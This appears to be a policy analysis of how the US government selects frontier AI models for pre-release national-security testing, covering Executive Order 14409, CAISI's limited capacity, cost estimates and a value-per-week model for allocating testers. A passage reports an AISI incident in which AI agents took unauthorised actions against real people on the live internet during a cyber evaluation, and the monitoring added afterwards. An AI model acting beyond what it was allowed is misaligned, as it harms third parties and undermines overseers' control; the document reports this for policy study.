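# Which AI models the US government should test: limited testing capacity and developers' need for clear thresholds

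## How the US government came to test AI models before release

Since 2024 the United States government has tested some of the most capable AI models before release, under voluntary agreements with their developers. The testing began with two companies and a new institute in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026 President Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence and cyber agency. Officials can examine only a few models closely, and the companies would like to know beforehand which of their models the government will pick.

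### What an evaluation is for

The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The Center for American Progress points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the term is relative. A model can drop out of the category because better ones appear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the field in the United States. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also build frontier models, as do Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

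A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. To measure hacking ability, for instance, testers can give the model software with a known flaw and record whether it finds the flaw and whether it then writes code that breaks in. Repeating this over many tasks of graded difficulty gives a score that testers can compare across models. The version of a model that customers use will often refuse to attack anything, and testers learn very little from a refusal about whether the model could have done it. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Because a full evaluation takes up expert time, testers may first run a screen, a brief check to decide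 which models get the full evaluation.

In July 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. CAISI put its overall abilities close to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. CAISI did not need permission to do this work, because anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, so officials can examine it before release only if the developer lets them.

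The government wants access to models before release because release gives everyone the same abilities at once. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, officials need to know that the flaws exist, and defenders need time to fix them before others can use the model. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, says that a review window "may increase the potential for earlier detection" of vulnerabilities and routes to abuse. The government also wants to use the models itself. An agency with early access can use a strong hacking model to test its own networks before an adversary can use it to attack them.

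### Agreements with five companies

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST after the president's 2023 executive order on AI. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies promised it access to their major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies suggestions for making the models safer.

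Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the testing continued. The institute became CAISI later that year, and the agreements were renegotiated to fit the new administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Specialists from other agencies could take part and gave regular feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

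Neither announcement contains a threshold, meaning a rule that decides which models go to review. Such a rule might be a number (such as the amount of training compute, which is the count of arithmetic operations used to train the model), a test result, or an official's judgement. The 2024 text has only the phrase "major new models". That vagueness probably caused few problems while two companies were taking part and no release date depended on whether a model qualified for review. The Congressional Research Service noted that the early agreements also did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some frontier companies.

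### Mythos and the drafting of the order

Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 changed the politics of AI testing. The company described Mythos as able to find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave it to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of leading financial executives.

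OpenAI soon followed. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that by 22 April the company was briefing federal agencies on its GPT-5.4-Cyber model and starting to brief the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). By then the NSA was testing Anthropic's Mythos, even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over safeguards.

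The companies decided who saw the models first. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argued that this made it "starkly clear" that developers were setting the pace of cybersecurity policy and the federal government was following. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing scheme based on the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines. The technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back, and the draft order that reached Trump in May proposed only voluntary sharing.

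The draft would still have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The version he signed on 2 June cut this period to 30 days. The only other notable change BGR found was that consultation with NIST now goes through the Secretary of Commerce. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result "a minor win for the tech industry" and doubted that Sacks had gained much, since Trump had signed practically the same document.

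### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) contains all the testing provisions. It gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the testing system: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

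Their first task was to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and others. Read literally, the clause lets the NSA's director decide where the threshold lies. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government work, takes it to cover the verdict on each model as well. That is the natural reading, since somebody has to apply the threshold. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Because the order's definition covers only cyber ability, it would exclude a model that could help someone design a pathogen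 but was poor at hacking.

The agencies' second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. Section 3 does not require developers to ask, nor does it empower the NSA to require them to submit a model.

If the answer is yes, the developer can give the government access for a pre-release review of up to 30 days, subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that receive a covered model before everyone else, such as operators of critical infrastructure. News accounts tend to describe the 30 days as a period before public release, but that may come a good deal later. A review could also be over in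 a week.

The government and the developer then select the trusted partners together. The stated aim is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. This connects with section 2 of the order, under which CISA is to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The designation therefore identifies a model as both worth inspecting and something defenders may want quickly.

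Section 3 ends with a provision that none of this may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Trump gave up little power by including it because, as the law and policy journal Just Security pointed out, a president could not lawfully create such a requirement unless an existing or new statute authorized it, and the order invokes no such statute.

Section 3 sets no passing standard, no procedure for handling a review that finds something alarming, and no penalty for a developer that declines to take part. It also gives no public definition of "covered frontier model", and agencies must carry out the whole order with money they already have. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if the agencies draw the criteria too narrowly.

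### Who does what

Responsibility is spread over several bodies, and the one with the longest record of testing unreleased commercial models has the smallest formal part.

| Body | Role under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|
| NSA (Department of War) | Its director makes the determination on covered frontier models; the agency co-leads the benchmark and the framework |
| Treasury | Co-leads the benchmark and the framework; runs a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches |
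| CISA (Department of Homeland Security) | Co-leads the benchmark and the framework; directs the cyber defence of civilian agencies and helps others obtain defensive tools |
| National Cyber Director (White House) | Advises at nearly every step, including on the NSA director's determination |
| CAISI (Department of Commerce) | No task of its own; the Secretary of Commerce advises through the director of NIST |

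The last row was disputed. Horizon reported that OpenAI and others in the industry said publicly that evaluation belonged in a civilian agency and that CAISI should keep its role. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that later in June administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. The pause cannot have been total or lasting, since the GLM-5.2 assessment came out the next month. The NSA's AI Security Center also works with CAISI on evaluations, so the two agencies' roles overlap in practice.

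Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the NSA has got with its part. In August a senior NSA official told Defense One (2026) of "a lot of conversations" with the frontier companies, but did not disclose whether any company had given the agency an unreleased model.

### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework had been completed by the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, called the text shown to the companies a "current draft" and thought it was unclear whether it was final. The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders depend on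 what people at the briefings told reporters.

Axios' *Scoop* is the most useful of these accounts because it includes the definition. A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The first criterion excludes open-weight models. The other two are not clearly defined, and it is not obvious how they fit with the order, which tests only cyber capability against a classified threshold. "National security risks" could also include biological weapons or much else. Whether a model is "state-of-the-art" depends on how it compares with other companies' models, so a developer cannot tell by testing only its own. The classified benchmark may make these criteria more precise, but a developer will learn this only when the government chooses to share the result.

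According to the same sources, the models would spend the 30 days in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could access them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, and many companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to fall outside the review. The advice about timing makes the order's offer of a ruling on models "under development" less useful, because a company that waits until its model is nearly finished will get the ruling close to its launch date.

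Companies can choose whether to join the framework, though they may feel pressure to do so. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Companies outside the briefings had to decide whether to opt in to terms they had not seen, which Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* called a complicated choice. It was also unclear who would count as a trusted partner, or whether any foreign government could, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

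There was activity around the framework in the autumn, but very little about its contents became public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unreleased on 10 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that on 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

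Two weeks later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner considers the arrangement de facto licensing, largely because the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market ten days after Trump signed the order. On 14 October, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Senators Cantwell and Rounds were urging the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory. As of early December, the framework's text does not appear to have been made public.

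Officials with few testers have good reason to keep the threshold for testing adjustable, so that they can focus on whichever models prove strongest. But a developer training a model wants to know months ahead whether it will meet the threshold, and needs the threshold to stay the same until release.

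## How much testing the government can do

CAISI is the only testing body in the system whose resources outsiders can estimate, and those resources are small. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. It also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computing. Estimates of its annual budget differ because it has these two sources of money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the budget at $10 million, while the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, uses $15 million.

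CAISI does not appear to publish a headcount, but two rough calculations give similar estimates. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, which suggests that CAISI has about thirty people if both counts cover the same kinds of job. The second calculation uses IFP's estimate that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, a budget of $10 million would pay for 29 people and $15 million for 43, with nothing left for computing.

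These thirty or forty people do many different jobs. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships. (CAISSI is CAISI's new name, short for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) None was hiring. Nine months earlier, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, NIST was looking for AI experts because CAISI was expanding to handle seventeen tasks from the administration's AI Action Plan.

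CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since then. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story in The Information, described a plan to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. The three make up roughly a tenth of CAISI's staff, though they may keep working on tests at the White House. ABC News also noted an argument that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

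CAISI, a small organisation, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since its first agreements in August 2024. The total probably includes both long and short studies, but it is the best figure available, since ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. CAISI can clearly test a fair number of models. Whether it could spend thirty days closely examining each one depends on the resources an evaluation requires.

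### What goes into an evaluation

Computing power is the easiest part of testing capacity to buy. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal for a much larger CAISI, cites an estimate that a cluster for evaluating frontier models needs only 128 to 512 advanced graphics processors. Meta used 16,000 to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. Testers run a finished model many times, which takes far less computing than training it.

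Secure buildings take much longer to set up. Some tests only require sending the model questions over a connection to the developer's servers. Others require the model's parameters, and whoever holds those has to protect them from theft by foreign governments. The proposal therefore calls for an air-gapped facility (one with no connection to outside networks) at Security Level 5, the highest level in a scheme devised by the research organisation RAND. Without such a facility, according to the proposal, the centre could not safely host the parameters of frontier models. The proposal puts the total cost of setting up the enlarged centre at $155 million to $275 million. Construction would begin only after a year, and the centre would reach full capacity after eighteen months or more.

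The government could shorten the wait by borrowing space at federally funded research centres. Mingyan Liu points out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory already have secure facilities and technical staff, and work under defence contracts. But their facilities might not satisfy a developer worried about losing its most valuable model.

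Qualified people are harder to find than processors, and money only partly helps. IFP bases its cost estimates on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and says that senior researchers and team leaders would have to earn more under special pay rules. CAISI employs only US citizens and expects them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. Anyone working on classified tests also needs a security clearance, and a higher salary doesn't speed up the background investigation. AI companies cannot simply lend the missing expertise, either. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that companies could not do national security evaluations on their own, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Testing whether a model could help build a weapon requires someone who knows how to build it, and many such experts already work for the government.

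The same specialists have to design the tests. IFP expects that a good set of tests can run for many years before it needs a major update, so the government could hire engineers to build the tests and later move those engineers to other work. That looks optimistic for hacking tests, because by July 2026 AISI was already comparing one of its existing tests with a newer one. Some tests also have no settled method that an agency could pay for. For example, IFP calls detecting backdoors (hidden behaviour planted in a model) an open research problem. A well-built test can also measure the wrong thing. Devin Lynch, formerly of the White House cyber office, wrote on LinkedIn that capability assessments "are only as good as the threat models behind them", meaning the assumptions about who might attack what, and how.

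Benchmarking a model is labour-intensive. A model's score depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and keeps it working through a long task, so evaluators have to try several arrangements to find out what the model can do at its best. They also have to interpret the results. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly, guessed the answer, or failed because the question was faulty. Software can do some of this reading, but a person still has to decide whether a failure shows a limit of the model or a mistake in the test.

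The last input is time with the model, which the government cannot buy. The developer decides when to hand the model over, and the review lasts at most thirty days. A larger staff can do more in that time, but some work has to happen in sequence because testers cannot investigate a surprising result until they have found it.

### The $84 million estimate

IFP made the most detailed public estimate of what a better CAISI would cost. It estimated the staff needed for each of the centre's tasks under the AI Action Plan and checked the result with people at leading evaluation organisations. Dividing each staff cost in the table by $350,000 gives the approximate number of posts.

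| Item | Annual cost | Approximate posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI worldwide and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Support staff, overhead, contracts and computing | up to $32.0 million | |
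| **Total** | **up to $84 million** | |

The four workstreams come to $52 million and nearly 150 people, a headcount at the top of the range of 80 to 150 technical staff in the Federation of American Scientists' proposal. IFP also assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical ones. It adds 10 per cent to salaries for overhead, then another 10 per cent for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing. At those rates, nearly all the money goes on staff, and computing costs less than $6 million a year.

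Less than a sixth of the $84 million pays for running evaluations, and that item also covers monitoring foreign AI and working with the intelligence agencies. Building the tests costs almost twice as much as that item. The $84 million covers the whole Action Plan programme, so an administration that wanted only to review unreleased models could spend much less. IFP also estimates that a limited version would cost $26 million. It would still run core tests on new American and foreign models, including tests for cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, but with less depth and less contact with industry. The president's budget request for the 2027 fiscal year is close to that amount, at $27 million.

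In other ways the estimate may be too low. It leaves out a secure building, which would cost more to set up than CAISI's entire annual budget under the plan. It assumes the same salary for everyone, which IFP acknowledges overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. It also covers only the tasks as of July 2025, so it excludes the classified thirty-day reviews that came with the executive order. IFP wants Congress to spend more on CAISI, which might be a reason to discount its total. But Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, arrived at a similar figure, close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

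### Britain's larger institute

Britain's AISI receives £66 million a year (about $80–90 million), which is six to eight times what CAISI gets, depending on whether one counts the loan. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. That figure reflects the size of the US budget more than the cost of testing, since the number of frontier models in the world is the same for both countries.

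The two institutes' published totals are surprisingly close. AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT (2026)), and CAISI has done 40-odd evaluations. AISI's total counts models while CAISI's counts evaluations, and an agency can evaluate one model several times. Even so, AISI's extra money has not gone into testing many more models. AISI also studies how to control AI systems and how they influence people, and awards more than £15 million in research grants.

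AISI may go deeper than CAISI with the models it does test. Transformer found that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for its Mythos and Fable models credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. That is suggestive, but it is weak evidence about CAISI's skill, because CAISI does part of its work in classified settings and developers could hardly publish those results. Transformer also reports that many people think CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

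### When a test goes wrong

AISI had a serious testing failure despite its money and experience. On 4 August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, as evaluators commonly do.

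The failure used up a lot of testing time. AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines. Staff then checked all 122 runs, with software scanning the records and experts reading them. They also notified the people affected, started an audit of past evaluations and discussed an independent review with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Most of this work must have fallen to people who would otherwise have been testing the next model.

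Every future AISI test will take more work to prepare and supervise because of this incident. AISI is adding finer controls on what its test machines can reach, and monitoring that can block an agent while the test is still running. It had relied on general security monitoring, which caught the activity only afterwards. It will also check more carefully that each task is correctly set up and solvable, because some of the instructions in this evaluation were wrong. Secure facilities will also need to stop the model from reaching outside systems, whereas the American proposals concentrate on preventing its theft.

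CAISI would have to handle an accident like this with a fraction of the staff. If its cyber team has about five people, one serious investigation could halt all its cyber testing for a while.

### Reviews against releases

The NSA has not disclosed how many people it assigns to testing AI models, how many models it can examine at once, or how long each examination takes. It probably has more secure space and more cleared hacking specialists than any civilian body because its ordinary work requires both, but that work also leaves less of each available for testing. Any public calculation therefore has to start from CAISI's capacity and may understate the government's total, perhaps by a lot.

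The demand for reviews is uncertain too, because the threshold for a covered frontier model is classified. As a low estimate, government officials or AISI are known to have dealt with at least six Anthropic and OpenAI models between April and July 2026: Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable from Anthropic, and GPT-5.4-Cyber, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 from OpenAI. This count comes from news and institute reports rather than a systematic dataset, so it may miss some. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* says that developers had "regularly introduced" models with abilities similar to those of Mythos since April. Six models in four months is four or five a quarter. If the other three companies with testing agreements produced models worth reviewing at the same rate per company, the total would be about eleven a quarter. This may be too high, because some of the companies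 are further from the frontier than others.

Suppose CAISI has thirty people divided evenly among its six teams. The cyber and frontier assessment teams, which would do most of the work on a covered model, would then have ten people between them. Suppose also that a full review occupies either five or ten people for thirty days. Each group of reviewers could then complete three reviews a quarter, one after another. The table shows how many full reviews this allows.

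| People available for reviews | Reviews per quarter, ten people each | Reviews per quarter, five people each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (CAISI's cyber and frontier assessment teams) | 3 | 6 |
| 30 (everyone at CAISI) | 9 | 18 |
| 39 (monitoring and evaluation staff in IFP's $84 million plan) | 9 | 21 |

The first row suggests that CAISI could complete three to six full reviews a quarter. That is roughly enough for Anthropic and OpenAI, and between a quarter and a half of what all five companies would need. CAISI has done about six evaluations a quarter, which fits the upper end of that range, although many of them probably took much less than thirty days. Reaching the capacity in the second row would require the biologists and the standards staff to stop all their other work. The third row suggests that IFP's plan could nearly meet or even exceed the demand from all five companies, once CAISI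 had found and cleared the people it needed.

These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions, especially the number of people per review, for which there is no public figure. The table also assumes that each review takes the maximum of thirty days. If the average were fifteen, every number in the table would double, and CAISI's two teams could handle six to twelve models a quarter. But the same staff also have work that the August framework leaves out, such as assessing GLM-5.2 and other open-weight models.

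Testing capacity is therefore scarce for long, close reviews but much less so for standard tests. AISI ran seven models through the same two cyber tests in a single exercise, and 78 of the 122 runs went to two models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An agency can run a standard test on almost any model it can access and reserve its specialists for the few that do best. The case for concentrating on the most capable systems starts from this division of work.

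Quarterly averages also don't show that companies watch one another and often release models close together. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber both appeared in April, and officials had to deal with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the early summer. If CAISI can run only two full reviews at once, a third model arriving in the same month must either wait or get a shorter review.

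## The case for concentrating on the most capable models

One way to allocate limited testing capacity is to test the most capable models first and let officials revise the list as better models appear. No senior official seems to have made the whole argument for this in public. Readers have to piece it together from officials' remarks, the views of outside experts who accept parts of it, and the design of the executive order and the August framework.

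The design favours a short list. The order tells agencies to "develop and maintain" a benchmarking process but sets no numerical threshold, so the NSA can raise or lower the threshold without a new order from the president. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that people familiar with the August framework expected it to cover the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part. Officials who wanted to survey the whole market would be unlikely to leave out Meta. But they may have kept the list short mainly to avoid burdening the industry, so the design is only indirect evidence of how they think about testers' time.

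Outside government, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations came closest to stating the argument, in his commentary in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*. If the definition of a covered frontier model is too narrow, he wrote, dangerous capabilities will reach the market without evaluation, but if it is too broad, the process "exhausts the limited talent available to do this work". Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of "frontier-defining models", because their abilities may be new, their risks are less well understood, and the government's expertise and sensitive data are especially useful there. It also calls for testing by companies and qualified outside evaluators, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows.

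### Where new abilities appear first

The premise is that a dangerous new ability will usually appear first in one of the strongest models. The best recent evidence comes from cryptography. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so human cryptographers had either missed them or kept quiet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

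Similar things had happened earlier in the year, beginning with Mythos in April. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

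This evidence is good but biased. Developers look hardest at their newest and strongest models, so they would tend to find new things there even if an older model could have done the same with equal effort. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether they gave the same problems to models already on sale. Matthew Ferren, the other Council on Foreign Relations expert, notes that researchers have reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about vulnerabilities with open-weight systems. Still, Mythos came first, and its arrival prompted people to look.

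A second difficulty is that company researchers made the December discoveries. Those discoveries show that there was something important to find in the strongest models, but not that a government team with thirty days would have found it, or anything the developers had missed.

Risks now emerge "during AI development itself", according to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). If so, the premise supports examining the strongest models early, while their developers are still using them only internally. Officials at the August briefings instead encouraged companies to submit models close to release.

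### The head start for defenders

Finding a weakness early is valuable only if someone can use the extra time. One reason Anthropic and OpenAI gave for testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release was that "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act". In this case, the companies told the government, the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography on 2 December, and both companies moved their own switch up from several years away to the first half of 2027.

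How long a head start lasts depends on who is catching up. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched its capabilities by early May, about a month later, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. But a rival American company can also restrict its model, so the time until anyone can download an equivalent matters more to defenders. GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that CAISI assessed in July, was roughly level in overall ability with a model OpenAI had released seven months before, though the gap in hacking could be shorter or longer. Companies also speak of months. In August more than 100 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, warned of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

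Ferren describes the whole order as an attempt to create such a window. He doubts that defenders can make full use of it, because installing patches is often harder than finding flaws, and school districts and water treatment plants often struggle with basic security. The federal government has also cut its cybersecurity workforce. If the head start is seven months and a small hospital takes a year to update its systems, the hospital would be exposed for five months even if the testers did excellent work.

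Defenders could get more from the window if they had the model as well as the list of flaws. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026) proposes a standing arrangement to give selected federal teams models for defensive work before release or close to it. This also favours the strongest models, since defenders gain little from early access to a model no more capable than those attackers already have.

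### What carries over to weaker models

Advocates of concentration can also argue that reviewing the strongest model reduces the work needed on the others. Nobody in government has said this publicly, but it is implicit in a system that examines a few models and then sends the results to a clearinghouse for patches. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw, neither later models nor human hackers can exploit it on an updated machine. The testers also learn what to look for, and can turn a surprising result into a standard task that takes little effort to run on dozens of other models.

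A clean result carries over to other models less reliably. If the strongest model cannot break into a certain kind of system, a weaker one probably can't either. But this isn't certain, Nguyen explains, because a model's abilities change with further training and with the software around it. A model that looks unremarkable in isolated testing could become "a potent cyber tool" as part of an automated system. Results from safeguard tests hardly carry over at all, because each developer trains its models to refuse dangerous requests in its own way. A test of Anthropic's safeguards is almost no help in judging Meta's.

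### The cost of a long list

CAISI's two most relevant teams could perhaps complete three to six full reviews a quarter. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models for dangerous behaviour, a claim that is hard to reconcile with CAISI's record of more than 40 evaluations. Tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters in Fort Meade, though the agency has not said how many test AI models.

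If the list of covered models grows and the staff does not, each model gets less time. Reviewers with less time can still run standard tests, but they are much less likely to confirm a subtle discovery. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) compares the two attacks that Anthropic published in July. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code on a weaker version of the scheme to see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a speed-up, which is harder to check. A machine-checked proof helps, but a human expert often has to confirm that the theorem matches the claim. Reviewers of the strongest models should expect more results like the AES one, and each could take much of a specialist's month.

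Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI, agrees that the capacity to check AI systems is not keeping up with their abilities, but he proposes a different remedy. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for public, standardised testing tools, which would reduce the resources each test needs rather than the number of models tested. The two remedies are compatible, but if the tools worked well enough, there would be less need to choose which models to test.

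### Cairncross's case for flexibility

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross made the best-known official argument against fixed rules on 4 August, the day companies went through the framework at the White House. Speaking at Black Hat, a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas, he said a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the necessary process. According to Nextgov, he wanted a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which the government and AI companies exchange information and respond quickly to problems.

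Besides advising the NSA's director on which models to cover, Cairncross may help run CAISI. The Commerce Secretary had invited him and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to manage it jointly, according to the story in The Information that Reuters relayed in October.

A more careful version of his point applies to the threshold for testing, although he was arguing against regulation in general and did not mention the threshold. His 48 hours are obviously rhetorical. Suppose that in April officials had written a rule covering every model at least as good at hacking as Mythos. At first it would have covered one model. By late August several developers had models with similar abilities, so the same number of testers would have had to test them all. Nguyen similarly worries that if the institutions can't keep pace, their tests will assess "yesterday's models against yesterday's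 threats".

A threshold that rises with the frontier keeps the list short, but models as good at hacking as Mythos will eventually drop off it. Supporters of a moving threshold can reply that by then defenders will have fixed the vulnerabilities Mythos could find. That depends on defenders patching them in time, which Ferren doubts.

### The value of a week of testing

A simple formula shows how these premises fit together. For each model, the value of a week of tester time is:

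**value per week = (p × a × L) / c**

Here p is the chance that a review finds something that neither the developer nor an earlier review has found. The second term, a, is the chance that the finding leads the developer to delay the release or add safeguards, or leads a software maker to issue a patch. L is the loss avoided if that happens, and c is the number of weeks the review takes. The first premise is that p is highest at the frontier. The head start and the carry-over to later models both make L larger there.

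A hypothetical team has twelve weeks and five models to consider. A full review takes four weeks, so the team can complete three. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has published real estimates. L is in millions of dollars.

| Model | p | a | L | Expected value of a full review | Value per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the strongest unreleased model | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 150 | 37.5 |
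| B: a close rival | 0.20 | 0.5 | 800 | 80 | 20 |
| C: a third company's best model | 0.10 | 0.5 | 600 | 30 | 7.5 |
| D: a model about six months behind | 0.04 | 0.5 | 400 | 8 | 2 |
| E: a smaller, older design | 0.02 | 0.5 | 400 | 4 | 1 |

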